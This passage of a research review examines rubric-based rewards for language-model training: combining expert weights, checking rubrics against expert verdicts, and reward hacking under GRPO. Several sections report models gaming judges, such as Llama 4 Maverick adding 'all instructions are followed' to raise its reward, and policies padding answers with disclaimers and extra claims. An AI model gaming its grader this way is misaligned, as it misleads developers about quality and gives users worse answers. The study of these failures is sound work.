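The table's methods of combining weights also produce different results for the two chest-pain answers. Answer A only urges emergency care, while answer B names the warning signs and uses plain language. A wins by 53.3 to 46.7 with the mean and by 62.5 to 37.5 with rescaled medians, but the two tie with independent markets. Physician 1 prefers A, Physician 3 prefers B, and Physician 2's weights make them equal, so any winner depends on how the developer combined the weights.

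Pan and colleagues would leave this comparison undecided. Their method starts with a set $\mathcal{W}$ of admissible weights. For each criterion $k$, $x_k$ is positive if the first answer is better, negative if the second is better and zero if they are equal. The method then calculates the smallest and largest possible lead:

$$\Big[\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\sum_k w_kx_k,\;\; \max_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\sum_k w_kx_k\Big]$$

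The first answer wins only if its lead over the second is positive at both ends of the range, and the second wins only if that lead is negative at both ends. A panel could allow every mixture of its members' weights, and then checking each member's own weights is enough. For A and B, the lead runs from −0.2 to 0.4, so neither wins.

They tested the idea on 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, in which people compared chatbots on four criteria and named an overall winner. The error rates below count only comparisons in which the rule chose a winner and the person had an overall preference.

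| Rule | Comparisons settled | Disagreed with the person |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at least as good on every criterion and better on one | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Every weight between 20% and 40% | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| As above, but safety up to 55% and minimum weights of 10% | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Equal weights, any lead counts | 87.8% | 1.9% |

The strictest rule leaves 22% of comparisons undecided. Limiting the weights to between 20% and 40% settles another 756, in all of which three criteria favor one answer and the fourth favors the other. The rule was wrong on 3.9% of these. Raising the upper limit on safety's weight to 55% leaves 238 of the 756 undecided again, because in those cases safety alone opposes the other three criteria. A panel that disagrees about how much safety should count can therefore see which verdicts depend on its weight.

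Equal weights settled far more comparisons and were still right about 98% of the time, which supports using simple weights. But they were wrong on about 13% of the extra comparisons, which the 20%-to-40% rule had left unsettled. These were 8% of the judgments that equal weights produced but contained 54% of the errors, so a developer with little expert time could use it on those comparisons.

All these error rates are probably too low, because the same person scored the criteria and chose the winner, and people may adjust their criterion scores to fit an overall preference. Pan and colleagues' other test used comparisons in which four people had each judged the same two answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The strictest rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%) when it used that person's own criterion judgments, and in 780 cases (28.8%) when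 it used the average judgments of the other three people. Using a single other person's judgments raised the error rate by a similar amount, so averaging was not the cause.

Disagreement about how good the answers were on each criterion was enough to cause those 780 errors. Choosing the wrong weights could not have caused them, because the strictest rule uses no weights. Checking a verdict against every admissible set of weights therefore does not prevent such errors, and a developer would also need to check it against each expert's own verdicts.

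Calculating the range of possible leads takes little compute, but using it in training is harder. GRPO requires a number for every answer, and treating an undecided pair as a tie would reward A and B equally, just as the original points did. A developer could train only on the settled comparisons, but the policy would then learn nothing about the trade-offs that divide the experts. Requiring every expert's support also gives experts a new way to report strategically. An expert who puts 90 of the 100 points on plain language can block any verdict in favor of a less readable answer, however strongly the others support it.

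## Whether a high rubric score means experts would approve

A rubric can score answers consistently and still be wrong about which is better. Under the chest-pain rubric's original points, a perfectly reliable judge would always give answers A and B 0.50 each. Those scores are not valid if physicians who read both answers would choose A, which urges emergency care, over B, which doesn't. To find out, a developer has to ask experts for a holistic judgment, an overall verdict given without the rubric, and compare it with the rubric totals. The developer should do this before training, because afterwards the policy will already have learned the rubric's errors.

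Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat a rubric and its judge as a single measuring instrument, since another judge may turn the same criteria into different scores. They test it for four properties:

- Structural adequacy: each criterion covers one behavior, has a clear scope and can be checked from the answer.
- Reliability: scores hold up across different judges, repeated runs and paraphrases of the criteria.
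- Preference fit: a judge using the rubric can predict which of two answers people preferred.
- Adversarial robustness: answers that defeat a criterion's purpose don't score highly on it.

For the last test, one model writes answers designed to exploit a criterion, and another checks whether the high-scoring ones are exploits. For example, an answer might say "call an ambulance" and then add that the pain is probably heartburn.

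One study compared six methods of producing general-purpose rubrics on four sets of human preferences, and none did best on every measure. The rubrics with the highest agreement between judges were not the hardest to exploit, and 30% of attacks still succeeded against the rubrics that were. With the rubrics that best matched human preferences, judges picked the answer people preferred in 68.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by guessing.

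### Physicians and judges with the same rubric

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is one of two medical benchmarks that give rubric scores some support. A small language model turned physicians' replies on medical forums into rubrics averaging six criteria, and two physicians graded a model's answers to 50 cases. When GPT-4.1 graded with the rubrics, its scores correlated at 0.54 with the physicians' average scores, compared with 0.26 when it rated general quality without a rubric. With only 50 cases, the 95% intervals run from about 0.31 to 0.71 and from −0.02 to 0.50, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

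The comparison also favors the rubric, because the physicians graded against the rubric's own criteria. If a criterion was missing or had the wrong weight, their scores would contain the same error. The correlation of 0.54 therefore mainly measures how well GPT-4.1's verdicts match the physicians', and it is not especially high for graders using the same list. It also compares scores across different cases, whereas GRPO compares answers to a single prompt. A judge could match the physicians' scores fairly well across cases by recognising which cases models find hard, without being able to tell which of 16 answers to one case is best.

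Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a panel of physicians and three language-model judges apply the same rubrics to answers to 200 cases from *MedRealMM*, a benchmark of real online consultations in China. The judges agreed with the physicians slightly less (Gwet's AC1 of 0.81 to 0.83) than with each other (0.87 to 0.89). The physicians gave the answers an average score of 59.5%, while the judges' averages ranged from 49.3% to 52.7%, mostly because the physicians gave credit more readily for merits. GPT-5's agreement with the physicians was 0.768 on positive criteria and 0.920 on negative ones. The higher figure may be largely due to faults being rare, since AC1 tends to be high when one verdict is much more common than the other.

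Another of their results is better evidence that the totals track quality. On 200 other cases, physicians with ample time and reference materials wrote new replies, which scored 60.1%. The replies that physicians had originally sent during routine work scored 50.3%. The more careful replies scored higher even though the rubrics were drafted with the original replies in view, which should have helped the originals.

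The consulting benchmark by Asthana and colleagues examines which parts of the score predict whether a piece of work is accepted, and the pass rate on the yes-or-no checks was the second-strongest predictor. The parts of the score predict acceptance because acceptance is calculated from them. An answer counts as accepted if no criterion scores zero, the five criteria average at least 2.5 out of 3 and the answer passes at least 80% of the checks. No consultant made a separate decision about whether to accept it.

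### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

Developers who use several judges often take disagreement between them as a sign that a criterion is unclear. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested a fix based on this idea. Five judges from three companies scored a sample of answers, and an editor model rewrote the clauses the judges disagreed on most. The editor saw the judges' reasons but no human ratings. In a control version, the editor rewrote the same number of clauses, chosen at random from the rest.

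The table gives the results on SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between the judges, and Kendall's tau measures how closely the ranking from their average scores matches the ranking from the experts' ratings. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

| Rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
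|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Most disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses clearly made the judges more consistent, but their agreement with the experts did not detectably change. The interval for that change runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain is possible. On HealthBench and on a set of chat dialogues, neither the judges' consistency nor their agreement with the experts changed enough to meet the criteria set in advance. The HealthBench test was weak because the edits affected only 15% of the items.

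The likely explanation is that an unclear clause has several readings, and the editor picks one without information about which the experts meant. If the edited clause requires a response to name only one warning sign, the judges will agree with each other, but a physician who wanted three will disagree with all of them. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses and a small set of human labels to decide what those clauses should mean.

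Judges can also make the same mistake, and any agreement statistic would count that as a success. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer asks the user no follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, two judges from different companies marked it as met for an answer that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so after correctly explaining that the answer failed.

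### Expert writing that scores below a model's

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports a larger failure. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. When asked which version was better, the judges chose the model's section over the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing of writer and judge. When the judges used rubrics written by GPT-5.6, the model's section scored higher every time.

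The rubrics were mostly checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A section that summarised the whole paper therefore scored well, while the expert's section lost marks for details its author had left out on purpose. Other rubrics may have the same weakness, since completeness is the largest category of criteria in HealthBench.

To fix this, Meta revised the prompt that a model uses to write the rubrics. For each paper in a small training set, the model writes a rubric for the missing section, and a judge uses it to score both the expert's text and a model's. An optimiser model then receives the prompt, the average gap between the two scores and the cases where the expert's text scored lower. It rewrites the prompt to widen the gap in the expert's favour "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", and the process repeats. A limit on the prompt's length keeps the optimiser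 from simply adding more requirements.

The researchers used eight papers for this and held out five others. Over seven rounds, the experts went from trailing the model by an average of 4.2 points on the held-out papers to leading by 2.76 at the peak. Most of the change came from the model's score, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the experts' rose from 3.4 to 5.0. The new rubrics reward brevity, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

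This method assumes that the published section is better, and a rubric could widen the gap between human and machine scores just by picking up signs of human authorship. But the human papers' lead over GPT-5.6 varied with their quality, which counts against that explanation. The lead was 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poor ones. The choice of judge still matters. When the smaller model Qwen3.5-27B used the new rubrics for stories and Wikipedia articles, it scored the machine's text above the human's.

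The human evidence is limited. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), which covered the work when Meta first published it in September, counted 38 human judgments, 18 of them by the researchers on sections of their own papers. All 38 compared a model trained on the new rubrics with the same model before training. None compared a model's section with the expert's original, so they can't confirm that readers also prefer the experts' sections, which score higher on the new rubrics.

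### Lawyers with and without a rubric

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. In it, 51 practising lawyers judged answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three intended levels of quality, prompted for different degrees of depth, precision and nuance. On each task, a lawyer either scored one answer at each level with an expert-written rubric or compared the answers in pairs without the rubric.

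The lawyers' pairwise choices favored the higher level 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for their rubric totals. When the lawyers' judgments were pooled for each task, the correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the choices and only 0.150 for the rubrics. This gap is wider because pooling magnifies a modest difference. Each comparison had about 17 judgments, and if they were independent, a majority would be right about 93% of the time using pairwise choices and 64% using rubric totals.

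Changing the weights probably would not have fixed the rubrics. When the researchers compared answers from different levels on each criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties, and changing a criterion's weight cannot separate answers that tie on it. The rubrics seem to have lacked criteria for much of what separated the levels.

Defenders of rubrics can reply that holistic judgment is unreliable and may be worse than adding up judgments of the separate parts, as it was in Dawes's studies. *JudgmentBench* partly supports them. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices only 66.2% of the time. The better answers also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers to reverse the difference in length, and estimated that about 66% of the preference method's advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share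 from the overall result would leave the preference method with a success rate of about 56%, barely above the rubrics' 54%.

That calculation is probably too harsh on the lawyers. Length may also explain some of the rubrics' success, and a longer legal analysis can be better because it deals with more of the difficulties. Dawes's results don't apply directly to legal memos either, because a memo has no later outcome to predict and its rubric may leave out what matters most. Neither the rubric total nor the expert's overall verdict is safe to use as the only standard.

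### Running a blind comparison

The answers should come from the policy that the developer plans to train, with several for each prompt, so that the test is relevant to training. Experts who did not write the rubric compare two answers to the same prompt, in random order, without seeing the rubric or knowing who wrote the answers. The judge then scores the same answers, and the developer calculates how often the experts' choice gets the higher total. Recording each answer's length lets the developer check whether the experts, the rubric or both favor longer answers.

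The result needs comparing with how often the experts agree with each other. Suppose one answer in every pair is really better, an expert picks it with probability $q$ and the rubric picks it with probability $s$, and their mistakes are independent. Then

$$P(\text{two experts agree}) = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

$$P(\text{rubric agrees with an expert}) = sq + (1-s)(1-q)$$

If two experts agree on 68% of pairs, $q$ is 0.8. Even a perfect rubric would then match a single expert only 80% of the time, and a rubric that matched 62% of the time would be right on 70% of pairs. The majority of five such experts would be right 94% of the time, so a panel is a much better standard than one person. Where experts disagree because they have different priorities, neither answer may be better, and those pairs need separate treatment. The sample also has to be fairly large. With 100 pairs, an agreement rate of 70%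 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and with 400 pairs the margin is still 4.5 points.

High overall agreement can hide bad weights. Answers A to D in the chest-pain example form six pairs. The original points, equal points and the swing weights all put five of those pairs in the same order, but A and B tie under the original points, B wins with equal points, and A wins with the swing weights. If a physician prefers A and agrees with the other five orderings, equal points would match the physician's preferences on 83% of pairs, and the only error would be ranking B, which never mentions an ambulance, above A. A developer should recompute the totals under several plausible sets of weights, find the pairs whose order changes and ask the experts for more verdicts on those.

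Preference data can also show which criteria to remove. Roy and colleagues dropped criteria on which the preferred answer too rarely scored higher, and judges' accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%. This method could drop criteria for rare dangers, because there is little preference data about them. The researchers separately rewrote criteria that attackers had exploited, and successful attacks fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement between judges.

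When an expert prefers the lower-scoring answer in a pair, the developer can show the expert the verdict on each criterion and ask again. A physician who chose answer C for its clear advice to call an ambulance may have overlooked the unsafe dose and will want to change the choice. If the physician still prefers the lower-scoring answer after seeing every verdict, either the rubric is missing a criterion or one of its weights is wrong.

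## What training against a rubric does to answers

A rubric that ranks a policy's answers correctly before training may rank them badly afterwards, because training changes the answers to earn more points. Economists studied a similar problem among employees long before language models existed.

### Paying for one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. A factory that pays by the piece runs the same risk if it can count the pieces but can't easily check their quality.

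Suppose a teacher divides the week between teaching tested skills and encouraging curiosity, and an hour of either is equally tiring. The teacher enjoys the job up to a point and will work 30 hours for a fixed salary, dividing them however the school likes. If the school adds a bonus for test scores, every hour moved from curiosity to test practice raises the teacher's pay without making the work more tiring. The teacher then spends no time on curiosity, however small the bonus. If the school considers lessons without any curiosity worthless, the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail.

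Tasks don't always compete so directly. If the employer can measure the first task exactly, can't measure the second at all, and wants the worker to do some of both, the model gives

$$\text{best bonus} = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. $C_{22}$ is how quickly unmeasured work becomes harder as the worker does more of it, and $C_{12}$ is how quickly it becomes harder as the worker does more measured work. If both values are 1 and the ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.5, the best bonus is half of what the measured work is worth. If the tasks help each other and the ratio is −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5 times what the measured work is worth.

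### From employees to language models

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI training. Their policy divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, only some of which the reward measures. If $w_i$ is the true value of quality $i$, $r_i$ is its weight in the reward and $\lambda$ is how far the reward drives the policy's behavior, the policy acts as if the quality's weight were

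$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the reward measures it}\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the reward measures coverage but not accuracy, all the true and reward weights are 1, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With 100 units of effort, the best split is 50 each, for a total quality of 14.1. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, accuracy's weight falls to 0.2 and it gets about 4 units of effort. Coverage rises from 7.1 to 9.8, accuracy falls from 7.1 to 2.0, and total quality drops to 11.8.

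Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking, in which a policy raises its measured reward at the expense of real quality, is inevitable. But their proof compares the trained policy with the best possible division of effort, not with the same policy before training, so it doesn't show that training makes answers worse.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a reward that omits some of the attributes people value, where all the attributes compete for shared resources. In this model, if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. In the paper's example of a recommender system, overall value rises at first, then falls as the system takes more and more resources from the omitted attributes.

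In one respect, a language model is like Holmstrom and Milgrom's workers, who do some unmeasured work without a bonus. It starts rubric training with some accuracy and brevity from its earlier training. A rubric reward that doesn't measure these qualities does nothing to preserve them.

The comparison with workers under contract is weaker in other respects. Workers have their own goals, whereas *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) notes that an AI's designer sets its goal. The paper adds that a conflict still arises when the stated reward differs from what people want. A worker can also read the contract and plan around it, whereas in ordinary rubric training the policy sees the prompt but not the rubric. GRPO can reinforce a shortcut only after it has appeared in the policy's sampled answers.

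Unlike a teacher, who has a fixed number of hours, a policy can often add a paragraph without removing anything. The extra text may still make the answer harder to use, and any new claim in it could be wrong. Some unmeasured qualities may also improve along with measured ones, as Wang and Huang acknowledge, since better reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

The economists' remedy of a smaller bonus doesn't transfer directly, because scaling every weight in a rubric by the same factor has no effect under GRPO. To weaken the incentive, a developer has to change the balance between criteria, stop training earlier or penalise drift from the original model more heavily.

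### Training with a weak and a strong judge

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an early, crude case of rubric hacking. When the team trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow instructions, the model began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving it higher rewards.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, studies the problem more systematically. It distinguishes two ways a reward can mislead. The judge may give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important even though the judge applies it correctly.

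The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they ran training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers with the same rubrics but was not used in training. Any gap between the judge's score and the panel's score therefore comes from their verdicts, not from the criteria or weights.

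On the untrained policy's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and its mistakes were mostly passing criteria that the majority had failed. In science, it made this mistake on 19.8% of all criteria and the opposite mistake on 4.4%.

To measure how training uses these mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate at each checkpoint, 25 training steps apart:

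$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria in the test prompts. $N$ is 1 if the training judge credits a criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. For example, if the judge newly credits an answer with urging emergency care (10 points) and naming warning signs (5 points), and the panel unanimously rejects only the first, the rate is 10/15, or 67%.

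| Subject | Weak judge, start to end | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

By the end of the weak-judge run in medicine, almost two-thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the strong judge, this share showed no upward trend. Even with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share in medicine under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

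The exploitation rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. If 60 new credits are correct and 40 are wrong, the rate is 40%. If the policy later has fewer real improvements left to make and only 20 new credits are correct, the same 40 mistakes give a rate of 67%. The scores are clearer evidence of hacking than this rate. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had fallen to 0.36 by step 450, while the judge's own score stayed at or near its highest level.

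Results were similar on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (a quarter, according to the paper). The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

The panel is a less reliable standard for checking the strong judge than for checking the weak one. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using other prompts and answers. In medicine, the panel members' macro-F1 ranged from 79.7 to 80.9, and the strong judge scored 80.2. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as closely as the panel members did, some of the "exploitation" in its runs may be ordinary disagreement between equally good graders. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so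 there is better reason to trust the panel over it.

### Three kinds of judging error

Across the four runs, the researchers found 53,447 cases in which the judge newly credited a criterion but the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each case, and the descriptions fell into three groups of similar size. The examples in this table are invented and use variations on the chest-pain criteria.

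| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for three warning signs with explanations, and the judge passes a bare list. |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | The answer says chest pain can be serious, and the judge infers that it urges emergency care. |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The answer says to see a doctor soon, and the judge counts this as urging emergency care. |

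The judge's instructions already required an answer to meet every part of a criterion, so repeating the rule would probably not prevent the most common error. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. GPT-5.4 explained the judges' mistakes but was also on the panel, so it had already disagreed with those judges.

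### Telling when training has stopped helping

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses only the policy, called the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric, ask it to write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

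$$\Delta = \text{average}\big[\ell(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt}) - \ell(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt, rubric})\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy comes to write the same way whether or not it is given the rubric.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Correlations this high are common between quantities that rise together and then level off, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score in every run. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end in every run, so it gave no warning in the two weak-judge runs.

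The gap measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't detect a problem with the rubric itself. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept improving until the end even though the answers were getting worse in ways the rubric didn't measure.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues also had the three panel models compare answers from before and after training with the strong judge on medical prompts. With the rubrics, the models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without them they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Both methods had a majority winner on 432 prompts, and the winner was the same on only 120. On 304 of the other 312, the trained policy won with the rubrics and the untrained policy won without them.

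The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table includes their ratings of the same policy's answers to HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Medical prompts, before and after | HealthBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
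| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

According to GPT-5.4 alone, training with either judge lowered the overall rating below the untrained policy's, but the weak judge lowered it much more. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

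The instructions for the rubric-free comparison probably exaggerate the decline. Under them, judges had to pay special attention to factual errors and score an answer listing many items with several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. The correctness scale also counts errors instead of measuring their share of the claims, so an answer that triples in length and keeps the same error rate will get a lower rating. Neutral instructions might have produced a smaller gap, though each of the three models preferred the untrained policy on 68% to 73% of prompts. In its own medical training runs, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found that a judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

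No humans took part in these comparisons, and at least one study with humans found the opposite. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's research plans to the original model's in 70% (±5.3 points) of judgments. The experts also checked the plans against rubrics, which may have influenced their preferences, but the result is still good evidence that rubric training doesn't always make answers worse.

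### Rewarding what is there and missing what is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues think the decline may come from an imbalance in the rubrics. A presence criterion asks whether an answer contains something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer. An absence criterion asks whether it avoids something, such as an error or an invented source. The sign of the weight doesn't affect the distinction, so the unsafe-dose criterion is an absence criterion whether it is worded as a penalty or a reward.

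A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 of the medical prompts by type. The next table shows each type's share of the total weight and how much of that weight the policy earned before and after training with the strong judge.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
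| Style and formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Freedom from factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Other limits and prohibitions | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which depend little on the question, so a policy can add them to almost any medical answer. The rise on presence criteria increased the total score by 13.4 points out of 100, and the fall on absence criteria lowered it by less than 0.2. In HealthBench, presence criteria have 76.1% of the weight and absence criteria 22.5%.

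This imbalance is natural because required content is easier to list than possible faults. A cardiologist can list five warning signs in a minute, but can't anticipate everything an answer might get wrong about chest pain. An answer could give the wrong aspirin dose, reassure a patient just because they are young, or bury correct advice under ten unlikely diagnoses.

A general criterion such as "contains no medical errors" covers most of these faults, but it is much harder to check because the judge has to verify every claim in the answer. For a presence criterion, the judge only needs to find one matching passage. A yes-or-no criterion also doesn't discourage errors after the first, since an answer with four false claims gets the same score on it as an answer with one.

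The policy also has to guess which criteria each rubric contains. When the researchers showed the untrained model the rubrics, the panel scored its medical answers at about 0.75, compared with 0.25 without the rubrics. So the model could already meet most of the criteria if it knew them. A policy that can't see the rubric can still raise its expected score by covering more points that a rubric might include. This may be why the trained policy's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average.

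The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. When the researchers compared answers to the same prompt across checkpoints, scores on presence criteria correlated with length (0.53), while scores on absence criteria did not. Presence scores also correlated with the number of false claims (0.20), but not with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). The additional errors therefore seem to come mainly from answers making more claims, not from a higher error rate per claim. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents the imbalance as the mechanism behind the decline, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. To test that claim, researchers would have to train policies on rubrics that differ only in their mix of presence and absence criteria.

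In instruction-following, by contrast, answers became 33% shorter when *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on expert-written rubrics from AdvancedIF. The instructions behind these rubrics often limit length and format or prohibit something, so a longer answer can lose points. But the task and the judge also differed, so the rubrics may not be the only reason.

The size of the imbalance depends on how researchers classify the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues' example of a style criterion, which requires "clear, jargon-free language", counts as a presence criterion. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a later study of the same problem, would probably classify it as an absence criterion, because its rules treat any criterion that includes a prohibition that way. But even if every style criterion were reclassified as absence, presence criteria would still have 79% of the weight.

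The training rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that a language model generated, so the study doesn't directly test training on rubrics written by experts. The researchers used HealthBench's physician-written rubrics only to test a policy trained on RubricHub, so the smaller decline on HealthBench doesn't show that training on physicians' rubrics would be safer. Because the researchers did only one training run for each combination of subject and judge, they also can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

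### When criteria stop rising together

These results weaken the case for equal weights, which depends on good answers tending to do well on most criteria at once. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains how that tendency can change. The paper assumes that a measured reward correlates with real quality across a starting policy's behavior. It defines reward hacking as optimising the measured reward in a way that breaks this correlation and leaves real quality lower than at the start. A correlation calculated before training can't rule this out, because it describes only the answers the original policy tended to write.

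Training may also change how scores on different criteria correlate. An untrained policy writes some answers that are good all round and others that are poor all round, so its scores on different criteria tend to rise and fall together. Training makes the poor answers rarer. The remaining answers may then differ mostly in their trade-offs, such as giving up brevity for coverage. That could make the correlations negative, as in McClelland's argument about choosing the best option.

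Mahmoud and colleagues didn't measure correlations between criteria among answers from a single checkpoint, so this remains a conjecture. Their average ratings for the qualities do diverge during training, however. In medicine, completeness rose by 1.07 points while the other four qualities fell by an average of 1.25. Whether training helped overall therefore depends on how the qualities are weighted. With equal weights, the trained policy scores 0.79 points lower, but it scores higher if completeness gets more than 54% of the weight and the others share the rest equally.

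Better weights alone probably wouldn't have exposed the problem. If presence and absence criteria had each carried half the total weight, scores for the same answers would still have risen by about 6.5 points, because the absence criteria captured almost none of the decline. The policy even scored slightly better on the criteria for factual errors, while the rubric-free judges rated its correctness lower. This supports the view that choosing the right criteria matters more than weighting them precisely.

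## Which countermeasures hold up under training

A stronger judge alone did not stop medical answers from growing longer and, according to judges without a rubric, less accurate. Other remedies change the weights, the formula, the rubric's wording or which criteria count at each step.

### Heavier weights for absence criteria

Presence criteria have about 90% of the weight in the RubricHub medical rubrics, so an obvious remedy is to give absence criteria more weight. *Eat Your Precision* tested this by having a language model raise the weights of the absence criteria, then training Qwen2.5-7B on the new rubrics with GRPO. Without seeing the rubrics, GPT-5.4 then chose between the trained and untrained models' answers.

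In the table, coverage is the weighted share of criteria met, and precision is the share of an answer's sentences that GPT-5.4 labeled both necessary and correct. The win rates are against the untrained model.

| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate, RubricHub | Win rate, HealthBench | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | – | 2,432 |
| Original weights | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
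| Heavier absence criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 18.5% | 8,457 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 71.6% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 74.1% | 3,533 |

Raising the weights changed very little. The policy still lost more than nine in ten comparisons, and its answers were nearly as long as before. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether better weights are enough, and in this case they were not, probably because a policy that pads its answers makes mistakes that no absence criterion covers. The researchers tried only one set of raised weights, so much heavier ones might do more.

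The two general criteria required every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They cover the right faults but probably give too little signal. If all 16 answers to a prompt contain at least one error, they all fail the correctness criterion, so it doesn't separate better answers from worse ones.

### Counting every sentence

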